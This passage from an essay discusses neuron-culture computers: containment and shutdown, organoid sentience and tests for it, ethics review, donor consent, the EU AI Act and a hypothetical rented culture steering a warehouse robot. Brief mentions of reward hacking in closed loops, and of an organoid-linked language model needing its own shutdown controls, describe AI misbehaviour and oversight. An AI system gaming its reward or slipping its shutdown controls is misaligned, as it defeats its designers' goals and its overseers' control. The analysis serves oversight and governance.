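Keeping the system in one place also helps less when its users are somewhere else, as in the digit study. The technicians beside the machine can stop it but may not know what its output controls. The remote users know what it controls, but they depend on the network to stop it. A provider could require customers to declare any physical equipment they connect and fit it with its own stop switch.

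A robot connected to a culture can still be dangerous after the culture has stopped. Schottlender and colleagues note in their survey that research groups have been connecting cultures to physical and simulated robots for two decades. A wheeled robot can usually brake, but an arm holding a heavy object may drop it if it loses power, and a drone has to land. Engineers therefore have to choose a safe state for each machine and build it into a local controller that works without a signal from the culture.

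The biggest gap in containment is the software connected to the neurons. DOOM Neuron's *training server* can load a saved encoder and decoder and resume training. Anyone with those files could run them on another computer and connect them to another culture, though they would probably need retraining. The software in the *Doom* system is a small program that can do little alone, but FinalSpark has connected its organoids to a large language model, which can write code and use other computers. Stopping the organoids would not stop the model, so its operators would also need the access controls and shutdown procedures used for any other AI agent.

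## Moral status, ethics review and law

Training, testing and stopping a living network all have practical drawbacks, such as lost time, money and evidence. If the tissue could suffer, some of these operations might also wrong it. Philosophers say something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, and the most widely accepted basis for this is sentience. In *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026) define sentience as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. The DishBrain team had used "sentient" to mean only responsive. Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026) note in *Integrating neural organoids and AI* that Kagan has since told *Nature*, "I wouldn't use the word sentient going forward".

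Few researchers think present cultures are sentient in the stronger sense. But overseers need to know what would follow if a later network were, because several of their tools involve repeatedly doing unpleasant things to the tissue.

### What sentience would change for an overseer

If the network were sentient, the four seconds of random pulses after each mistake might be unpleasant. Avoiding the pulses wouldn't be enough to show that the network finds them unpleasant, since plant roots grow away from light and presumably don't find it unpleasant.

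Thorough testing would multiply a culture's exposure to random pulses. If the feedback stayed on during a test of 30,000 trials, a culture that read 95.6% of the digits correctly would receive random pulses for about 88 minutes, and one that was guessing would receive them for nearly 17 hours. Evaluators would also need to test dozens of cultures to check for the occasional dangerous one. Committees that approve animal experiments ask researchers to use as few animals as will answer the question. Even the minimum number of cultures needed to detect rare failures is large, so safety testing would conflict with the cultures' welfare.

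Silencing is harder to judge, partly because theories of consciousness disagree about it. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network broadcasts it widely, so a silent network would experience nothing. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system can affect one another, so a network whose neurons are quiet but able to fire might still be conscious. If so, an experience might continue after an operator stopped the stimulation, but a drug such as tetrodotoxin, which prevents neurons from firing, would end it. However, long silencing has killed cells in some cultures.

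If a culture were sentient, ending its life support would kill a being that nobody could restore. Philosophers disagree about whether a painless death harms a being that has no wishes for its future. If it doesn't, painlessly killing a simple sentient culture would matter less than giving it months of unpleasant feedback. Either way, an operator could no longer treat a final shutdown as a minor precaution, as a software developer can.

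An operator could still disconnect the outputs on mere suspicion, because doing so doesn't touch the tissue. Recording is also harmless once the electrodes are in place. A monitor for seizure-like activity would protect the tissue and the people near the robot. Testing sister cultures with inputs that might damage them would be the hardest step to justify.

### Reasons for doubt

Kagan considers sentience in present cultures very unlikely. He works for a company that sells them, but his co-authors on the consensus paper, mostly university ethicists, philosophers and lawyers, agree that current organoids very likely lack the necessary complexity. Organoids are small, immature and poorly supplied with oxygen, and they model parts of a brain without the connections between its regions. Ishida and colleagues also report an argument that experience requires complex interaction with an outside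 world, which an organoid in a dish does not have.

The last of these reasons is weaker for a living computer, because engineers build a closed loop to give the tissue something to interact with. *Pong* offers far less to interact with than an insect's environment does, but the argument weakens somewhat as the tasks become richer. Ishida and colleagues call for particular caution when researchers connect organoids to computers, though they leave a full treatment of such systems for later work.

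Harris and colleagues compare organoids with brain tissue that surgeons have removed from patients. This tissue can be much larger than an organoid, has a mature structure, and may have helped form memories. Yet scientists generally regard it as having no consciousness or moral status, so it would be odd to worry more about an organoid. This is a good argument for consistency, but it relies on a convention that nobody has tested, and someone could respond by worrying about both. Surgical slices also usually live for days or weeks and, unlike some organoids, are not rented out for training.

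Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, argue that it is premature to confidently dismiss that possibility. Heart organoids start to beat once they are mature enough. Brain organoids also organise themselves, and some produce rhythms like those of preterm infants. Wood and colleagues therefore ask sceptics to name a principle that would let every other brain function develop in a dish but not consciousness.

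Wood and colleagues ask a fair question, but it doesn't establish that consciousness is likely. A heart cell can beat alone, whereas consciousness may depend on an arrangement of brain regions that organoids never form. Their argument also covers only organoids that contain several brain regions, or assembloids that join them, so it doesn't apply to the CL1's flat layer of cortical neurons.

How worried someone should be also depends on whether a system's material matters to consciousness. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block conclude that AI made from silicon is unlikely to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, criticises their sharp separation of intelligence from consciousness and says another part of their case rests on theories in which consciousness depends on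 what a system is made of. For someone who accepts those theories, that part of the case does not apply to a computer made of neurons. Someone who thinks only the computation matters has more reason to ask whether a large language model is conscious than to ask the same about a neuron culture that can barely play *Pong*.

### From embedded ethics to a halt

Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, in *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, want ethicists to work alongside scientists from the start, an approach they call embedded ethics. They helped launch the field of organoid intelligence and see large benefits in medicine and computing. The Baltimore Declaration, from the same movement, urges researchers to pursue these benefits while guarding against unintended consciousness and protecting cell donors.

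An ethicist in the laboratory can object to an experiment before it happens, while the design is still easy to change. How well this works depends on who employs the ethicist and whether the scientists have to listen. The approach also suits a university group better than a cloud service, whose customers write their own experiments and may never meet anyone from the laboratory.

Others argue for precaution. Ishida and colleagues endorse a moderate version, in which an organoid gets protection once there is plausible evidence that it might be sentient. Experiments on it would then go through a review like the one for animal experiments, which would consider whether the goal is important, whether the method can achieve it, whether a better option exists, and whether the means are excessive. The closer the tissue seems to sentience, the stronger the justification would have to be.

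Ishida and colleagues oppose a ban partly because organoids can replace laboratory animals, which are much more likely to suffer. This argument is strong for drug testing but weak for computing, where the alternative to a culture is usually a silicon chip. A chip can tell 0 from 1 more accurately than any culture, and there is little reason to think it suffers. If a plausible case for sentience arose, commercial computing would probably fail the third question long before medical research did.

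Elan Ohayon, who directs the Green Neuroscience Laboratory in San Diego, argued in 2019 that researchers were close to crossing an ethical line and might already have crossed it. He wanted funders to freeze any work with a reasonable chance of producing sentient organoids. Funders would struggle to decide what counts as a reasonable chance, because there is no agreed way to detect sentience. The freeze would stop valuable medical work if they set the threshold too low and would have no effect if they set it too high.

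A narrower proposal would halt commercial sales but allow research to continue. Its supporters compare the possible future industry to factory farming. They argue that once companies compete on price, those that spend money on their tissue's welfare may lose to those that don't, and customers will get used to the product. Stopping sales would then be much harder than it is now, while there are few customers and little revenue. The economic pressure is real, but the argument depends on future networks being sentient, and a ban today would cover products that almost certainly are not. A rule that took effect only when specified evidence of sentience appeared would avoid this, provided someone was responsible for looking for that evidence.

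Harris and colleagues think the whole debate takes attention from better-documented problems, such as contaminated cell lines and insecure software. They class consciousness in systems that combine organoids and AI as "possible", meaning there is no evidence for or against it. They use "plausible" for reward hacking in closed loops, where a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. Their ranking seems right for current machines. They accept that concerns about consciousness would justify action if several independent signs of it appeared together.

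### Tests for sentience

The best-developed candidate comes from hospitals. The perturbational complexity index measures how the brain responds to a magnetic pulse, and helps doctors to judge whether an unresponsive patient is conscious. The review *Brain Organoids* lists it among the methods that researchers have proposed for organoids. Software divides the response into a grid, with a row for each place and a column for each moment, and enters 1 wherever activity is clearly above its usual level and 0 elsewhere. The index is

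PCI = c log₂ L / (L H)

where L is the number of squares in the grid, c is the number of different patterns that a compression program needs to rebuild it, and H is the entropy of the mix of 0s and 1s. The score is low if the response is the same everywhere, as it tends to be in deep sleep, and higher if it is widespread and varied. In a 2016 study of 150 people, a threshold of 0.31 separated every conscious state from every unconscious one.

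That threshold has no established meaning for a culture. Doctors could set it because people can say whether they were awake or dreaming, which no organoid can do. A grid of random 0s and 1s also scores close to 1, as a very complex response would. In people, researchers remove most of the noise by averaging over a couple of hundred pulses, but that many pulses might change an organoid, as about 40 strong ones seemed to in Nadimi and colleagues' experiment.

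Global workspace theory suggests looking for "ignition", a sudden and lasting spread of activity when a stimulus becomes conscious. But cultures often produce bursts that spread across the whole network after a single pulse. Recorded on 60 electrodes, these bursts could look much like ignition, although neuroscientists usually regard them as a sign of immature wiring.

Stanislas Dehaene, who did much to develop global workspace theory, and the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni proposed an experimental framework for organoids in the journal *Neuron* in November 2026. Weiler (2026) reports in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* that Melloni doesn't think present organoids are conscious, but considers it conceivable that future ones will be and wants scientists to work out tests for consciousness now. Starting early is sensible because a company would find it easier to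 accept a threshold before its own product had crossed it.

The dispute between theories of consciousness will carry over into any framework. Ishida and colleagues point out that integrated information theory and global workspace theory have completely different implications for organoids. Under the first, a fairly simple network could have a little consciousness, while the second requires a large-scale architecture for sharing information. In 2025, a consortium that Melloni helped to lead tested predictions of both theories on 256 people, and the results contradicted parts of each. Experiments on organoids are unlikely to settle the dispute, since experiments on people, who can describe what they see, haven't yet done so.

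Neuroscience News reports a more basic objection from Hakwan Lau and colleagues, who argue that many common experiments fail to separate experience from information processing in general. A test with this flaw might give a positive result for any network that processes information well, including a phone.

UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced plans for an organoid version of the Turing test that would assess problem-solving and address the potential for consciousness. Problem-solving is easier to measure, but a system could do it without feeling anything. Biologists studying animals often test trade-offs instead, such as whether a hermit crab will put up with a shock to keep a good shell. A similar test on a trained culture would be hard to interpret, because experimenters choose feedback that changes its behaviour. They would need to show that the culture flexibly weighs drawbacks against benefits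 in situations it wasn't trained for.

### Organoids that live for five years

Many of the doubts about organoid sentience rest on the organoids' immaturity. The Transmitter reports that organoid quality usually declines after three or four months, at a stage equivalent to a second-trimester fetal brain. *Human brain organoids record the passage of time over multiple years* (Faravelli, Antón-Bolaños and colleagues, 2025) describes human cortical organoids that were maintained for much longer. *Nature* published the study in August 2026.

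Tangermann (2026), in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, reports that the team grew 34 organoids and sequenced their RNA every six months for five years to see which genes were active. The earlier record was 694 days. Each organoid was about the size of a peppercorn and contained more than a million cells, according to Harvard. Some organoids in the same laboratory are older, and The New York Times (2025) put the oldest at seven years.

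The organoids aged on a human-like schedule. Their gene activity, and the chemical marks on their DNA that change with age, came to resemble those of brains late in pregnancy and after birth. They also developed more mature types of neuron and more mature spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, according to Nature Asia (2026). Harvard's statement describes the organoids as retaining "memories of their own histories", which refers to molecular records in the cells, not to remembering events.

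These results weaken one of the sceptics' premises. In April 2026, Ishida and colleagues wrote that current methods don't produce organoids that mature beyond parts of an early prenatal brain. That claim was out of date four months later, at least for genes and cell types, so anyone who had relied on immaturity alone would have to reconsider.

Although their cells matured, the organoids did not become small infants' brains. Mature cells can sit in a network that has no senses, no body and few of the brain's regions, and the published summaries describe the cells much more than what the network computes. ScienceAlert reports that the organoids progressively lost neurons, although some survived for close to six years. The team slowed the loss with a nutrient fluid that kept the neurons firing. If this holds for other tissue, silencing a mature organoid's neurons for long periods would harm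 it whether or not it felt anything.

The neurons in living computers still last only months. If engineers could keep neurons alive on electrodes for five years, an operator could train a network for much longer, which would make it more useful, and the operator would lose more by discarding it. The initial ethics review would also become less informative over time. A committee that approved an experiment on tissue resembling a second-trimester brain might be responsible five years later for tissue with many of the cellular features of a child's cortex.

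### Who reviews the tissue

The most influential guidelines are those of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), which are voluntary unless a funder, journal or employer requires them. They exempt most work on brain organoids in a dish from specialist review, on the ground that there is "no biological evidence to suggest any issues of concern", as Wood and colleagues quote them. Under the guidelines, researchers should also watch for issues that may arise as organoids mature for longer or as laboratories join several into an assembloid. This applies to assembloids and to organoids grown for five years, but researchers are themselves responsible for noticing any issues.

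Other reviewers see only part of the field. In the United States, federal rules on human subjects generally don't cover cells that researchers can't trace to a donor, and federal policy on laboratory animals covers living vertebrates. The Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) adds that university boards judge one project at a time, professional societies update their guidelines too slowly, and no international body monitors the whole field. Ishida and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the law, which recognises human subjects, animals, human tissue and research materials, because an organoid doesn't fit neatly into any of those categories.

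In November 2025, seventy scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering fifty years earlier. Sergiu Pașca, who develops assembloids at Stanford, and the legal scholar Hank Greely organised the meeting. In *Science*, they and 15 colleagues had called for continuous international oversight. Participants agreed that an oversight system should spread authority across regions, include patients as partners, and have funding for five to ten years. It would track new capabilities and alert researchers when they need a specialist review.

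The follow-up in 2026 has so far produced more plans and discussion than rules. The Dana Foundation's report, published in September, describes a two- to three-year process leading to draft guidelines and a system for monitoring the field. *From Principles to Practice* (Montojo, 2026) lists open questions about donors, animals that receive human tissue, and when a study exceeds a committee's usual expertise. In October, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced a group that will write best-practice guidance for Britain (*New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*). Melloni and others are campaigning for an international body to regulate organoid research.

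These efforts come from medicine and reflect its priorities. The Dana Foundation's account of the oversight gap raises questions about sentience, transplants into animals, consent, bioweapons and clinics that sell unproven treatments. It mentions biocomputing as one example of how fast the field is moving, but doesn't address whether a machine controlled by neurons behaves safely.

### What donors agreed to

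A cell donor can give broad consent, which allows many kinds of research within a general framework, or specific consent, which covers a stated purpose. Ishida and colleagues want clear standards that balance the two, and better explanations for donors.

A donor who gave broad consent may have agreed to research on brain disease, and even to companies profiting from it, without expecting commercial computing, such as strangers renting the resulting neurons to play a shooting game. Some people feel a special connection to organoids grown from their cells. The neurons don't carry the donor's personality, but people can reasonably care what others do with their tissue even when it can't affect them. A consent form could address this in a few sentences that list computing, use by remote customers and control of machines, and let the donor refuse each one.

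If a donor withdrew consent, the company could stop growing new cultures from their cells, but it might also have to destroy trained networks that it could not copy first. Customers would then lose whatever those networks had learned, and investigators could lose evidence about an accident. The consent form should therefore state the limits of withdrawal.

Donors have rarely received a share of the profits. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's highest court held that a patient did not own the cells that doctors had taken from him and developed into a valuable cell line. Some consent forms now exclude financial claims, though Ishida and colleagues see signs that claims of "unjust enrichment", which allege that someone has unfairly profited at another's expense, might change this.

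### Whether AI law applies

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, biological or organic systems count as machine-based if they provide computing capacity, which could include neurons on a chip. The guidelines don't bind courts, which make the final interpretation of the Act.

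Most current hybrids would probably meet the definition even without that interpretation. For example, the *Doom* player has an encoder and decoder trained by reinforcement learning, and the Braille reader has a trained classifier. Systems like DishBrain and the one in the navigation study are harder to classify, because people wrote the encoder and decoder by hand and only the tissue adapts. If a court treated the tissue as an accessory, only a few fixed rules would remain, and the Commission's guidelines generally exclude systems of that kind. If it treated the tissue as part of the machine, the system would infer its outputs in the ordinary sense of the Act. The second reading makes more sense, because otherwise a developer could avoid the law by moving the learning from software into cells.

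Meeting the definition doesn't trigger many duties by itself. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which covers most current work. Its detailed requirements apply mainly to "high-risk" uses, such as managing critical infrastructure or screening job applicants. Providers of such systems must keep logs, test accuracy, and let a person stop the system safely. An operator could meet the last requirement by disconnecting the culture's outputs.

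The rules for systems that keep learning are a worse fit for living cultures. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider determined the change in advance and described it in the original assessment. A software developer can do this by describing the update rule, but the provider of a culture can't, because nobody can predict its spontaneous changes. The provider could instead set limits on drift in advance and promise a new assessment if the culture exceeds them, but regulators would have to accept those limits in place of a description of the changes.

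Other parts of AI law depend on the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, each a single calculation such as an addition. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶. A culture performs no floating-point operations. Suppose a regulator counted each signal that crosses a synapse as one operation, and assumed that each neuron has 1,000 synapses and fires once a second. Over a six-month life, a CL1 culture would then perform

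800,000 × 1,000 × 1.6 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations

which is almost a billion times below the European threshold.

The same method would also fail to flag much more capable tissue. A human brain with 86 billion neurons and 7,000 synapses per neuron would perform about 4 × 10²³ operations in its first twenty years, about one twenty-sixth of the threshold. Counting a hundred operations per signal would put it above the threshold. Since nobody knows the right conversion, the thresholds can't serve as a warning for living networks. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities, which would be a better basis here.

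Safety frameworks at frontier AI companies also rely heavily on capabilities. A test of whether a system can help build a weapon could apply to neurons as easily as to silicon. But each company wrote its framework for its own models, so commitments by Anthropic or OpenAI don't bind Cortical Labs or FinalSpark.

### A rented culture that steers a robot

Suppose a German logistics company rents a CL1 in Melbourne and uses it to steer a wheeled robot around a warehouse. This is not far-fetched as engineering. Hartung and colleagues describe work in Alysson Muotri's laboratory in which an organoid's activity controlled a spider-shaped robot, and the robot's sensors sent pulses back to the organoid when it came near a wall. Responsibility for checking the German system might fall out like this:

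| Reviewer | What it would check in the tissue | What it would check in the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Committee that approved the cell donation | Consent and permitted uses | Nothing |
| Specialist stem cell review under ISSCR guidelines | Usually nothing, because of the exemption | Nothing |
| Cortical Labs | Health of the cells, and any limits on pulses | Only what the customer declares |
| Machinery safety assessor | Nothing, unless the tissue affects a safety function | Speed, brakes, emergency stop |
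| AI Act authority | Reliability, if the use is high-risk | Effects on people, if the use is high-risk |
| The logistics company | Spikes that the interface reports | Day-to-day performance |

The robot would get the most legal scrutiny. European machinery law requires the manufacturer to assess its risks, and a new regulation, due to apply from January 2027, has special rules for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Lawyers could argue about whether plasticity in living cells counts as machine learning. The company could avoid that argument by using ordinary software, running after the decoder, for every safety function, which would also be better engineering.

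None of these reviewers is clearly responsible for assessing the tissue and the behaviour together, and some changes would be visible only to someone who did. For example, a programmer in Germany might find that the robot has fewer collisions if the random pulses after each one last forty seconds instead of four. A machinery assessor would see a safer robot, but the tissue would receive ten times as much possibly aversive stimulation per collision. A remote customer can make this change in one line of code, years after the donation committee finished its work, so nobody concerned with the tissue might see it.

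A change can also make earlier safety tests less useful without requiring new consent. After six months, technicians in Melbourne replace the dying culture that steers the warehouse robot with a new one from the same cell line. The technicians consider this routine maintenance, and the original consent still covers it. But the robot is now controlled by a different network, so tests of the old one have lost most of their value to the warehouse.

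If someone were hurt, it would be unclear who should pay. The customer wrote the feedback rule and the provider maintained the cells, but neither could have known exactly what the network had learned. Ishida and colleagues note that the law on harm from organoids combined with AI and machines is unsettled.

Contracts could close part of this gap before any legislature acts. The provider could require customers to declare what their culture controls and to get approval for feedback outside set limits. The contract could also require the provider to tell customers before it changes the tissue, so that they can stop the robot and test again. One reviewing body would then need to receive both parties' records. At first, this would probably have to be a small panel that includes a member of an animal ethics committee, who would understand the welfare questions, and a machinery assessor, who would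 understand the braking distances.
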